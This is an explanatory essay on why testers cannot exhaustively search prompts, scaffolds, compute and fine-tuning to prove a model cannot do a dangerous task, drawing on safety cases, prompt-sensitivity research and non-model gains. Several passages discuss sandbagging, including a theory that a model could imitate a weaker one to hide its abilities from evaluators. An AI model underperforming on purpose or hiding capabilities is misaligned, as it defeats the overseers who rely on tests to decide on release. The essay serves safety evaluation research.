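# Why the space of language model elicitation strategies cannot be searched exhaustively

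## What elicitation is and what a claim of inability requires

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text, including answers, computer code and commands for other programs. The same model can fail a task when someone types only a question and solve it when someone adds tools or lets it work for longer. Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show what it can do on a task.

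AI companies and government institutes do elicitation work before a model's release, taking the most care with tasks that could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to build biological weapons. If the testers cannot get the model to perform a dangerous task, the developer may offer their failure as a reason to release it. An inability claim is the claim, made to support release, that a model cannot perform a given dangerous task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines it strictly to mean that the system is incapable of the task even with every safeguard removed. The paper focuses on inability because it gives the simplest argument for safety. A developer who can show it does not need to show that filters would catch the model's output or that the model would behave well.

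### A task that a model fails and then solves

In capture-the-flag exercises, security trainers hide a random string, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and a player who retrieves it has found and used the flaw. These exercises suit model testing because a computer can grade them. Suppose a tester gives a model the source code of a small practice server and asks for an input that would reveal the flag. In all 20 attempts, the model correctly identifies the faulty function but gets the details of the input wrong.

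The text the tester typed is the prompt, and rewriting it is the easiest change to try. The tester might ask the model to reason before answering, or paste in a worked solution to another exercise. A larger change is to give the model a tool, in this case a shell, a command line where it can compile the server's code, run it and read the error messages. A model only produces text, so another program has to pass its commands to the shell and return the results. That program is called the scaffold, or harness. It supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and controls when the run ends.

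In this case the scaffold stops after 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model crashes the server twice, begins to work out why, and reaches the limit. It scores 0 out of 20 again. The tester raises the limit to 200,000 tokens and changes nothing else. Now the model tries an input, reads the crash report, corrects the input and tries again, and it captures the flag on 14 attempts out of 20. The tester has increased test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens. The tester could also have used fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few hundred solved exercises. Fine-tuning is the only method on the list that changes the model's weights, which are its internal numbers.

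An elicitation strategy is one complete way of using a model, including the prompt, tools, scaffold, compute budget and any fine-tuning. The definition covers these parts together because they interact. For example, the shell gave no improvement at 5,000 tokens. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes the same interaction in cyber agents, which outperform their base models by combining added machinery for detecting flaws with enough compute to test many exploits. A strategy family is a set of strategies that share one mechanism, such as reasoning before answering or access to tools.

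Real cases can be as extreme as the invented one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, performed on a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. In the first published results, the model exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Then a research effort called Project Naptime built a new scaffold, and the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A developer who had stopped at the first result would have reported something close to inability.

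### Capability as a maximum

People in the field use the word "capability" loosely. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, list the lack of a rigorous conception of it among their open problems. A simple definition is enough for the dispute over inability. Let P(m, s, t) be the elicited performance of model m under strategy s on task t: its average score, or its success rate where the task is pass or fail. Capability is then the best performance over some set of strategies S:

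C(m, t, S) = the maximum of P(m, s, t) over all s in S

If S contains only the plain question and the shell with 5,000 tokens, the model in the example has a capability of 0. Adding the long-budget strategy to S raises it to 0.7. The model is the same in both cases, so "can this model do it?" has no definite answer until someone specifies what S contains. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI models, similarly criticizes capability claims that leave out the elicitation behind them, because they are really claims about a testing configuration.

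Even careful inability claims can leave S open. Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the argument as unusually explicit, but they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the scaffolds, long-term memory and tools that might surround it.

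Adding strategies to S can raise the maximum score but never lower it. Testers try only a finite part of S, so their best score is a lower bound on the model's capability, which may be much higher. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and the best score any strategy could obtain. A gap can arise because testers are careless or because the model deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

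The task counts as dangerous above some threshold, say a success rate of 0.5. The model is able to do the task if at least one strategy in S reaches that threshold, and unable if none does. One successful strategy is therefore enough to prove ability, but proving inability requires ruling out every strategy in S, and each failure rules out only the strategy that was tried.

A single success is enough to prove an ability, but the ability belongs to the model and the elicitation strategy together. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, planted nine flaws in a C program of about 550 lines and set a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) to find them. Inside a full pipeline, with pattern matching and test inputs written by hand, the system found all nine. When they removed the hand-built parts, the model could not trigger any of the flaws, and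 it pointed to the right line of code for only two. Conventional program analysis accounted for nearly all of the system's success. In the extreme case, a prompt that contains the solution makes any model "able". S therefore has to exclude strategies that do the task themselves, or the tester has to subtract what the strategy achieves without the model.

Luck is a smaller worry, because nobody guesses a random string. One captured flag is therefore good evidence of skill, but it is little evidence of how often the model would succeed. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates a ceiling, the share of tasks a model solves on at least one attempt, from a floor, the share it solves on every attempt. In one constructed example, the ceiling is 90% and the floor is zero. Which figure matters depends on the harm. The ceiling matters for an attacker who can retry quietly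 and check the result, while something nearer the floor matters for one whose first mistake raises an alarm.

### The argument against inability claims

OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, published on 5 December 2024, reports safety tests for its reasoning model o1. It says that readers should treat the results as "a lower bound for potential risks", because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, said much the same about its own o1 results. Its testers had already improved the model's performance a lot by adapting the scaffold, and they judged that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused the tools. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected mainly that many of OpenAI's tests had used an earlier version of the model than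 the one on sale, but he also argued that a decision about safety needs an upper bound on risk, not a lower one.

A reader's comment under that post, also from December 2024, explained why. The commenter wrote that elicitation by default supplies existence proofs and rarely if ever completeness proofs. A prompt that gets the model to do the task is strong evidence that it can, but failed prompts cannot show that it is unable to, because no one can search the vast space of reasonable prompts exhaustively. Arguments for incapability therefore rely on an unstated assumption that the testers tried as hard as anyone could after release. The commenter thought this almost certainly false, because far more people use a model after release than test it beforehand.

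The comment speaks of prompts. Extended to whole strategies, the argument runs as follows.

1. An inability claim covers every strategy in S.
2. S is too large to enumerate.
3. S grows after the test.
4. Results on the tested strategies do not bound the results on the untested ones.

Conclusion: testing cannot establish inability.

The first premise is true by definition. A developer can make the claim easier to defend by shrinking S, as in a bounded inability claim, which covers only what an actor with stated skill, money and time could elicit. The claim still covers everything left in S. Few people dispute the second premise, although size alone doesn't make a space unknowable, since some very large spaces are easy to search. On the third premise, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) pointed out early that a model might one day use other models as tools, including models that did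 not exist when it was tested.

The argument depends most on premise 4. If testers could justify a number g such that no strategy in S beats their best result by more than g, they could add g to their best score. If the sum stayed below the danger threshold, they would have shown inability, however many strategies they had left untried. A g that also covered future strategies would deal with premise 3. In the running example, the best score after the first two strategies was 0 and the threshold was 0.5, so the tester needed grounds for a g below 0.5, but the real gap was at least 0.7.

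The main reply to the argument is a claim about g. According to this concentration claim, a few strategy families yield most of the performance that elicitation can add. If that is right, a tester who has used those families well has little more performance to find, and premise 4 is false in practice.

Barnett and Thiergart defend premise 4 in general terms by arguing that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited a capability as well as possible. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a more specific reason. Testers often plot success against test-time compute, and a curve that goes flat may equally reflect a limit of the model or a limit of the set-up. If the tester in the example had allowed 200,000 tokens but no shell, the model could have spent them all on guesses it couldn't check, and the resulting flat curve would have looked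 like inability.

### Exhaustive search and adequate search

The conclusion also depends on what "establish" means. If it means "prove beyond any possible exception", the argument is sound, but the same reasoning would show that no finite series of trials can establish that a drug is safe, and regulators approve drugs anyway. If it means "make probable enough to act on", premise 4 has to be much stronger. It must claim that failures on the tested strategies are poor evidence about the rest of S, not just that an untested strategy might succeed. Whether that is true is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tasks and models. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly graded the strength of Google DeepMind's evidence. They found that the tests moderately confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the relevant skills on the tasks the company had designed, and only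 weakly confirmed that the model lacked those skills in the settings where it would be used.

Nobody thinks exhaustive search is possible, so the dispute is over how much elicitation, and of what kinds, is adequate to make a failure informative. The December 2024 commenter also thought that adequate search was possible. Testers could get a reasonable upper bound, in the commenter's view, if they had some advantage over later users, such as a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, or permission to do a little fine-tuning. The commenter added that companies seldom grant a large advantage. Clymer (2025), in *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, similarly defines elicitation as a procedure for putting an upper bound on what a model might achieve in a given deployment, so testers who have only a lower bound have not finished eliciting.

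Developers' published standards are also standards of adequacy. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) quotes two. OpenAI tests "with the best presently-available scaffolds", which fixes S at the date of the test. Google DeepMind aims to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model", which includes scaffolds nobody has built yet and so requires a forecast.

Goemans and colleagues are more exact about when to stop. For the most demanding cases, they want testers to keep revising prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until spurious failures disappear and returns diminish. Ideally, testers would continue as long as any known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. This rule is good for catching sloppy work, but testers can observe diminishing returns only for the methods they have tried. A tester who only reworded the plain question about the practice server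 would see returns vanish by the third version, with every score at zero, without having tried the shell. Goemans and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending conservative thresholds, so that a later rise in performance would not necessarily reach a dangerous level. That margin protects against surprises only if it is wider than g, which cannot be determined from a stopping rule.

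## How large the space is and when a large space can still be searched

Counting prompts alone confirms the argument's second premise, that S, the set of strategies, is too large to enumerate. A model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000. A prompt of 100 tokens, about one paragraph, can have any of those tokens in each position, so there are (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible prompts of that length. A billion computers that each tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^36 of them.

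There are fewer possible scaffolds, but each one costs more to test. Suppose a tester must make eight design choices, such as which tools to provide, how much of its own history the model sees, whether it writes a plan first and when the run stops. With five options for each choice, there are 5^8 = 390,625 configurations. If a proper test of one configuration costs $1,000, testing them all costs about $390 million for just one model with one prompt and no fine-tuning.

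Fine-tuning adds settings that can't be counted this way, such as the size of each training step, because they vary continuously. Even among the choices that can be counted, there are more than 10^580 ways to pick a training set of 300 solved exercises from a pool of 10,000.

### Why size alone proves little

Nearly all of the 10^500 prompts are gibberish, and many of the rest are different wordings of the same request. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studied a case small enough to check every prompt. Its models predicted sequences of coin flips, where the number of heads and tails matters but their order doesn't. There are 2^100 possible prompts of 100 flips, but only 101 distinct cases, one for each possible number of heads. When the paper ranked all possible prompts by how well they worked, it found a group that did almost as well as the best one, and this group grew as the permitted prompts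 got longer. A search that finds any prompt in the group gets nearly the best score.

Training a language model is itself a search through a space far larger than any list of scaffolds. A model may have hundreds of billions of weights, each of which can take many values. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. After enough steps, it reaches a good set of weights, having tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

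Gradient descent shows that a search can find good points in a vast space without covering most of it. But nobody can show that the point it reaches is the best one, and a tester who claims that a model can't do a task needs to know how the model does at the best one. The method also needs a slope to follow, which means that scores have to differ between nearby points. If a model fails the practice server on all 20 attempts under every wording, the tester can't tell from the scores which wording came closest.

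Suppose the eight choices in the scaffold example do not interact, so that each option changes the score by a fixed amount whatever the other seven choices are. A tester can then measure one starting configuration and change one choice at a time, which takes 1 + 8 × 4 = 33 configurations because each choice has four alternatives. The tester can calculate the other 390,592 scores from these 33 and identify the best configuration.

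If pairs of choices can interact, each of the 28 pairs needs 4 × 4 = 16 more numbers to describe it, which brings the total to 481. If choices can interact in any combination, the model needs a separate number for every configuration.

| Which choices can interact | Numbers to estimate | Minimum cost at $1,000 per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | $33,000 |
| Pairs | 481 | $481,000 |
| Pairs and triples | 4,065 | about $4.1 million |
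| Any combination | 390,625 | about $390 million |

The space is the same size in every row, but the rows differ in how much testing one configuration reveals about the others. In the last row, it reveals nothing. Premise 4, that results on the tested strategies do not bound the results on the untested ones, is therefore a claim about the structure of the space. The test counts are minimums, since scores are noisy and a careful tester would repeat the runs.

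The practice server shows how a wrong assumption about structure can lead a tester to conclude falsely that a model can't do a task. The model scored 0 with the shell and 5,000 tokens, and it would probably have done no better with 200,000 tokens and no shell. A tester who assumed that the shell and the token budget don't interact would add two improvements of zero and predict a score of 0 for the shell with 200,000 tokens, but that combination scored 0.7. Allowing for interactions between pairs of settings would have prevented the error only if the tester had run that pair. If success had also required a particular prompt, testing pairs would not have been enough.

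### Search without any structure

David Wolpert and William Macready worked out the extreme case in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They took a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, considered every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, and gave each assignment equal weight. Write f for an assignment, d for the list of scores that a search has seen after m tests, and a and b for any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice. Then

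sum over all f of P(d | f, m, a) = sum over all f of P(d | f, m, b)

A sophisticated search does no better than random guessing when its performance is averaged equally over all possible assignments of scores to strategies, because the scores already seen then carry no information about the rest.

For a pass-or-fail task, the extreme case of premise 4 is that all 2^N patterns of success and failure across N strategies are equally likely. After any number of failures, each untested strategy would still have a probability of one half of succeeding. Even with only 20 strategies left untested, the probability that all of them fail would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Testers therefore could not support a claim that the model cannot do the task until they had tried almost every strategy.

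The same calculation shows why the assumption rarely holds. If it held, half of all strategies would succeed at any task with any model, so a random string of characters would have an even chance of getting a tiny model to break into a bank. Adding a space to a successful prompt would also leave it with only an even chance of working. Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved in 2001 that the result applies to a set of equally weighted problems exactly when shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint showed two years later that such sets are a vanishingly small share of all possible sets.

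So the no-free-lunch theorems do not prove premise 4 for language models. But they do show that anyone who treats failed tests as evidence about untried strategies is relying on some regularity in the space, and should be able to name it and give evidence for it.

### What prompts can make a model do

One theoretical result seems to suggest that there is no limit to what a prompt can bring out. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting is Turing complete. This means that there is a single fixed-size transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) for which every computable function has a prompt that makes the transformer compute it, for inputs of any length. A computable function is anything a computer program could calculate with unlimited time and memory.

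The proof turns the prompt into a program. Qiu and colleagues describe a simple machine with two tapes and a few instructions: move left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction, halt. Any program can be written as a list of these instructions, and the list becomes the prompt. The transformer carries out the instructions, writing a record of each step into its output so that it can look up the machine's current state. This record is a chain of thought, and the proof requires it. Earlier work had shown that transformers that answer immediately cannot even tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

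For every task a computer can do, some prompt gets this transformer to do it, so a claim that no prompt would work is false. A tester also couldn't get far by inspecting prompts, because no general procedure can decide from a program's text what the program will eventually do. Computer scientists call this problem undecidable.

Three things limit what the proof implies for real models. Qiu and colleagues built their transformer by hand to execute instructions, and a model trained on text may not execute them reliably. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and an unlimited number of steps, while a real model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle at once. Once both the prompt and the output have a maximum length, every run ends, and a tester could in principle settle the question by running every prompt. The problem is then no longer undecidable, but it is still intractable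 because there may be 10^500 prompts to run. The general version of this bounded problem is to decide whether any input up to a certain length makes a given program succeed within a certain number of steps. This problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases, though particular cases can be easy.

The third limit matters most for inability claims. The prompt in the proof contains the whole method for solving the task. Much like the hand-built pipeline of Riegler and colleagues, it does the task itself, so it does not belong in S. Testers worry about fairly ordinary prompts that supply no solution but still elicit a skill the model learned in training. The theorem does not show whether any such prompts exist, or how many.

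In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues tested whether a short prompt could make a trained language model choose a particular next token. They placed prompts of up to 10 tokens in front of short Wikipedia passages. One of their models, Falcon-7b, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10^48 possible 10-token prompts. They searched for prompts using gradients to suggest which tokens to swap. Across 5,000 passages and all the models they tested, they found a prompt that produced the passage's true next token more than 97% of the time.

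The search did much worse when Bhargava and colleagues picked target tokens uniformly, from the most to the least likely. For Falcon-7b it reached only 46% of them. They treat their success rates as lower bounds, so the other 54% may still be reachable. Among the targets the search reached, unlikely tokens needed about as long a prompt as likely ones, and some of the least likely became the model's first choice after four or fewer added tokens.

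Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper bound, which is rare in this field, on how much a prompt can contribute to the output of one self-attention layer, the component that lets a transformer pass information between tokens. They separated the layer's output into a part that comes from the fixed text and a part that comes from the prompt. A prompt of k tokens can contribute at most k × γ, where γ is calculated from the layer's weights, the fixed text and a limit on the size of the prompt's internal representations. If the fixed text pushes the output off target by more than k × γ, no prompt of that length can correct it. The theorem rules out every such prompt without testing any, as a proof that a model cannot do something would have to. However, the bound loosens as the prompt gets longer, and it covers only a single layer. A working model stacks many of these layers with other components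 between them, and the researchers leave the extension to full transformer blocks as an open problem.

### When trying everything would not be enough

The argument so far has assumed that testers who tried every strategy would know what the model can do. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that even exhaustive testing gives no upper bound on what the model can do unless the model cooperates. The theory starts by grouping inputs that an agent cannot tell apart. This grouping is called a partition, and the agent's reply can depend only on which group an input falls into.

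Color vision illustrates the main result, which is that a candidate can hide the ability to tell two things apart but cannot fake it. Suppose a candidate can tell red from green and the examiner cannot. The candidate can answer as though the red and green cards were identical, and the examiner will never notice. Now suppose the candidate confuses blue with yellow and the examiner does not. The candidate has to give the same answer for a blue card and a yellow card, so one answer will be wrong and the examiner will see it.

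Mahran proves this for every test that an evaluator is able to grade. A model that passes them all draws at least the distinctions that the evaluator draws, and may draw any number of others. If a model fails, we can conclude that it lacks a distinction only by assuming that it would have passed if it could. A related result on sandbagging is that a model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws can in principle copy the weaker model's replies exactly, so an evaluator who sees only replies cannot tell them apart. Better prompts do not help, because they only give the evaluator more replies.

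The theory is narrower than its conclusion suggests. It covers what a model can distinguish, which is necessary for competence but far from sufficient, since a program that repeats its input can distinguish every input without understanding any of them. The theory also shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a real model could compute it. It does not cover fine-tuning, which changes the model under test.

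If a model gives a weaker model's replies to every input in S, nobody limited to S can get more out of it than out of the weaker model. The hidden skill becomes dangerous when users have something the testers lacked, such as altered weights or inputs that let the model detect that it is no longer being tested. Mahran's results are consistent with this, since passing tests within a limited scope certifies nothing outside it. Testers can therefore cover every condition available to them and still miss some that arise in real use.

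Even when a model is honest, an evaluator may be unable to score its answers correctly. A computer can check whether a model has captured the flag in a security challenge, but a grader who cannot tell a workable laboratory protocol from a flawed one may give the wrong score to a strategy that produces either. Trying more strategies would not correct that error.

### How regular the space of prompts is

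If similar prompts usually got similar scores, testing a few would reveal a lot about the others like them, but early measurements found large differences. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and punctuation, and not their meaning. Accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model. In one task, removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

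They also tested whether the space was smooth. In a smooth space, two small changes in a row would often move accuracy in the same direction. For each of 24 tasks, they sampled 300 sequences of three formats, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4% of the sequences for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the other tasks. Three scores in random order would do so 33.3% of the time, so they found no sign that the space was smooth.

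The scoring method may explain part of this. In the smoothness test, Sclar and colleagues first counted an answer as correct only if the output began with the exact expected text, and 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they instead checked which of the permitted answers the model assigned the highest probability, only 11% did. Each accuracy score was also based on just 250 examples, so chance could have distorted many of the smaller differences.

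In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the scoring problem using seven newer models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. They compared rigid scoring rules with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the rigid rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point, because Gemma-2 had been giving the right answers in forms that the rigid rule rejected. The judge also made rankings of four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation between them from 0.30 to 0.92.

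This removes much of the apparent roughness in average scores, but less of it for individual questions. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science problems. The answers were all correct or all wrong under the 12 templates for only 52% of the questions, compared with 73% across all six benchmarks. Some of the changes may be lucky guesses, since GPQA is multiple choice. Even so, an average can be stable while the results on many tasks depend on the wording, and a claim that a model cannot do something is often about one task.

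Work from 2026 has not settled how sensitive current models are. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes which preserve a prompt's meaning can reduce average performance by up to about 21%, and that the best models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from typing errors alone. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also treats high sensitivity as well documented, although its evidence includes older models such as Llama-2-70B-chat, whose best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. These results are less worrying for elicitation, since a tester who writes clean prompts loses nothing to typing errors. The elicitation gap depends on whether some prompt does much better than the tester's, and evidence that damaged prompts do worse doesn't show whether such a prompt exists.

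*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found that, across 132,000 prompt variations, prompts with higher average performance were also more stable when their style changed. If this holds generally, performance varies less around good prompts than around others, and a tester who has found a good prompt has little to gain from rewording it. A very different prompt could still do better.

The degree of regularity also depends on the task. *SAGE* (2026) measured how far apart in meaning two prompts could be before one's score stopped helping to predict the other's. This distance was about 3.6 times as long for FiNER, a task of labeling items in financial documents, as for two other tasks. One of those was AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps, which is closer to the agent work that worries safety testers. *Diverse Prompts* (2025) found only weak correlations between the features of prompts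 and how well they worked. Longer prompts went with slightly worse results on some tasks and slightly better results on others. Anwar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that years of research had produced no way to guarantee that a prompt is the best one for its task, and these later measurements don't provide one either.

### The single-prompt ceiling

A mathematics contest in 2026 tested how well models can perform with prompting alone. In *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, the mathematician Terence Tao announced the competition, run with Damek Davis and the SAIR Foundation and based on 22 million solved problems in algebra. Each problem is to determine whether one equation implies another for every magma, a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements and no further requirements. In the first stage, contestants submitted a single text prompt of at most 10 kilobytes, and the organizers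 gave it to three fixed models without tools or fine-tuning. More than 1,000 people took part.

*Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) reports five weeks of work on more than 40 prompts, mainly for the open model gpt-oss-120b. On 400 hard problems, the model scored 59.75% with no added guidance and 79.25% with the best prompt. The next best prompt tested at full scale reached 71.8%. Longer prompts did not reliably help, and the longest scored 54% on a sample of 50 problems. One prompt was good at recognizing true implications and another at recognizing false ones, but a prompt that combined them performed close to their average on both. Cázares calls the result a single-prompt ceiling, meaning a region where further changes stop producing reliable gains rather than an absolute limit.

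In the organizers' own evaluation, the best prompt from the local search scored 55.5%, below the 56.3% that the model scored with no guidance. The runner-up scored 65.3%. The best prompt had told the model to look first for a shortcut that proves an implication true. Cázares thinks this rule suited the local problems but caused errors on the official ones. A tester who saw only the local results might have taken them as support for an inability claim, since a long and varied search had stopped finding improvements.

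Other entries failed to transfer in the same way. The contest had three public sets of hard problems, and Cázares compares official scores on two of them, hard2 and hard3. One contestant's prompt scored 99.0% on hard2 and 56.3% on hard3. Another, which its creator had labeled overfitted, scored 51.0% and 81.3%. Of the 13 public entries with results on both sets, only one exceeded 65% on each. Some of the highest scores may come from prompts that included answers to the published problems, which would make them poor evidence of the model's skill. Still, scores on hard2 varied widely with the same model. Cázares's two leading prompts scored 41.0% and 48.0%, so anyone who had tested only those would have been 51 points short of the best known result.

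The contest also produced examples of interactions that make it unsafe to test one choice at a time. With Cázares's best prompt, the model Gemma 4 31B scored 50% when it could write up to 2,048 tokens and 85% when it could write up to 8,192, though the higher score comes from only 20 problems. With the lower limit, it ran out of tokens before it could finish looking for a counterexample and answered "true" every time. The best model also depended on the problems. *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, another contestant's account, describes a prompt with which gpt-oss-120b scored 77.8% on normal problems and Gemma scored 52.0%. On the extra-hard problems, Gemma scored 65.8% and gpt-oss-120b scored 49.7%.

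The ceiling applied only to prompts. In the contest's second stage, teams submitted programs that had to prove each answer or give a counterexample. Kissas (2026), in *Rózsa*, describes a Python solver that handled 199 of 200 problems. The solver is a conventional search program, so its score doesn't measure what gpt-oss-120b can do. But it does show how little one could learn from the prompt results about the same model with a shell, where it might write and run its own search.

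Even when thousands of people plateau at the same score, the limit may come from their method rather than the model. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyzes a fine-tuning contest with 4,355 teams, where the median score was 0.85 and only 66 teams scored above 0.87. The paper's author and the winners of the prize for best method independently trained models on worked solutions from hand-written solvers, and both stopped at about 0.85. The first-place team reached 0.92 by reformulating the problem to change what the model memorized and what it computed. A tester who took 0.85 as the model's limit would therefore have had an elicitation gap of at least 0.07. That gap would overturn an inability claim if the danger threshold was 0.9, but not if it was well above 0.92.

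## Strategies that appear only after a model has been tested

Suppose the tester of the practice server could run every prompt, scaffold and fine-tuning set available today, and the best scored 0.3, below the danger threshold of 0.5. The elicitation gap would be zero that day. Six months later, a company releases a debugger designed for language models, someone connects the same model to it, and the score rises to 0.6. The inability claim is now false, even though the tester made no mistake and the model's weights haven't changed.

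The argument's third premise, that S grows after the test, concerns this kind of failure. It would hold even if S were small enough to search completely. S grows every time someone writes a new sentence, but nearly all of that growth makes no difference. An inability claim fails only if a new strategy beats the best old one by more than the margin the developer left below the threshold. To do that, the strategy usually has to use something the testers lacked, such as a new tool, new data, another model, or a method nobody had thought of, like chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers found after OpenAI had released GPT-3. A longer search could not have found a strategy that relies on a tool that didn't exist yet. It could have helped if the winning strategy was available all along and the testers never ran it, but in that case the cause of the failure is the size of S, not its growth.

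### Where later gains come from

In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gain" for an improvement that doesn't come from a better base model. They divide these improvements into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

Inference gain comes from spending more computation while the model works. It can help weaker models catch up with stronger ones. The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting once researchers had it repeatedly merge several of its own attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which is generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Extra computation had done little for earlier models, but reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made later ones much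 better at using it. A tester therefore can't assume that a new model's performance will level off where an old one's did.

Falling token prices can make more strategies affordable without anyone inventing a new technique. An actor with $10,000 can then pay for longer runs, so even an inability claim limited to that budget comes to cover strategies that were too expensive when the model was tested.

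Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, including tools, elaborate prompts, teams of agents and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's developers. Goemans and colleagues also cite the scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the fall of 2025. They think most systems built on top of models add little that matters for safety. The exceptions worry them because a scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and others can copy it freely once someone publishes the design. They also argue that simple tools add less as models improve, while complex systems of many agents may add more. If so, testers who rely on experience with last year's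 model could overestimate or underestimate the gain.

Asset gain comes from combining a model with something that its developer and testers cannot get, such as classified data on pathogens, undisclosed software flaws or a government's private range for practicing cyberattacks. These examples are hypothetical, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gain is hard to estimate. They suggest it could be large, citing earlier research in which specialized data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Some of these assets already exist when the model is tested, but the testers have no access to them. Few actors hold such assets, so testers can mostly ignore them when making a claim only about ordinary criminals.

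The paper also considers continual learning, in which a model would keep learning after release. This would be a deeper problem for testers because it would change m itself, whereas the other gains only add strategies to S.

Under "Alternative Views", Goemans and colleagues answer the objection that the base model still limits what scaffolds and extra computation can achieve. The objection has some force, since Big Sleep and other well-known systems used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more actors can do dangerous things as widely accessible systems become more capable, even if the most capable systems still depend on frontier models. This is a reason to distrust claims that weaker models can't do something, since those are the models that later strategies improve. But in this reply they don't dispute that each model has a limit, or estimate how far that limit lies above the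 test result. They also consider the objection that alternatives to testing models, such as monitoring cloud computing, are premature or unworkable, and they concede many of the practical obstacles.

They expect inference gain to be the easiest to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computation and performance. Systems gain is harder to extrapolate, and even the current level of asset gain is difficult to measure. If they are right, premise 3 is a smaller obstacle when the likely improvement comes from using more tokens than when it comes from an unknown tool or a secret data set.

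### The unit distance conjecture

Two mathematical results from 2026 show how much can depend on how people use a model. Neither involves a dangerous task, but proofs are easier to check than most of what safety testers measure.

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a carefully scaled square grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. The model's proof uses ideas from algebraic number theory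 that specialists knew well but had not applied to this question.

OpenAI described a general-purpose model with no training specifically for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proofs. In OpenAI's podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, the researchers said they had chosen a subset of Erdős's problems to find the upper limit of their models' ability. Two internal models produced correct solutions. The set-up was much like ordinary ChatGPT, with web access and the ability to run code. When the researchers later varied the amount of computation, the success rate rose to almost 50%.

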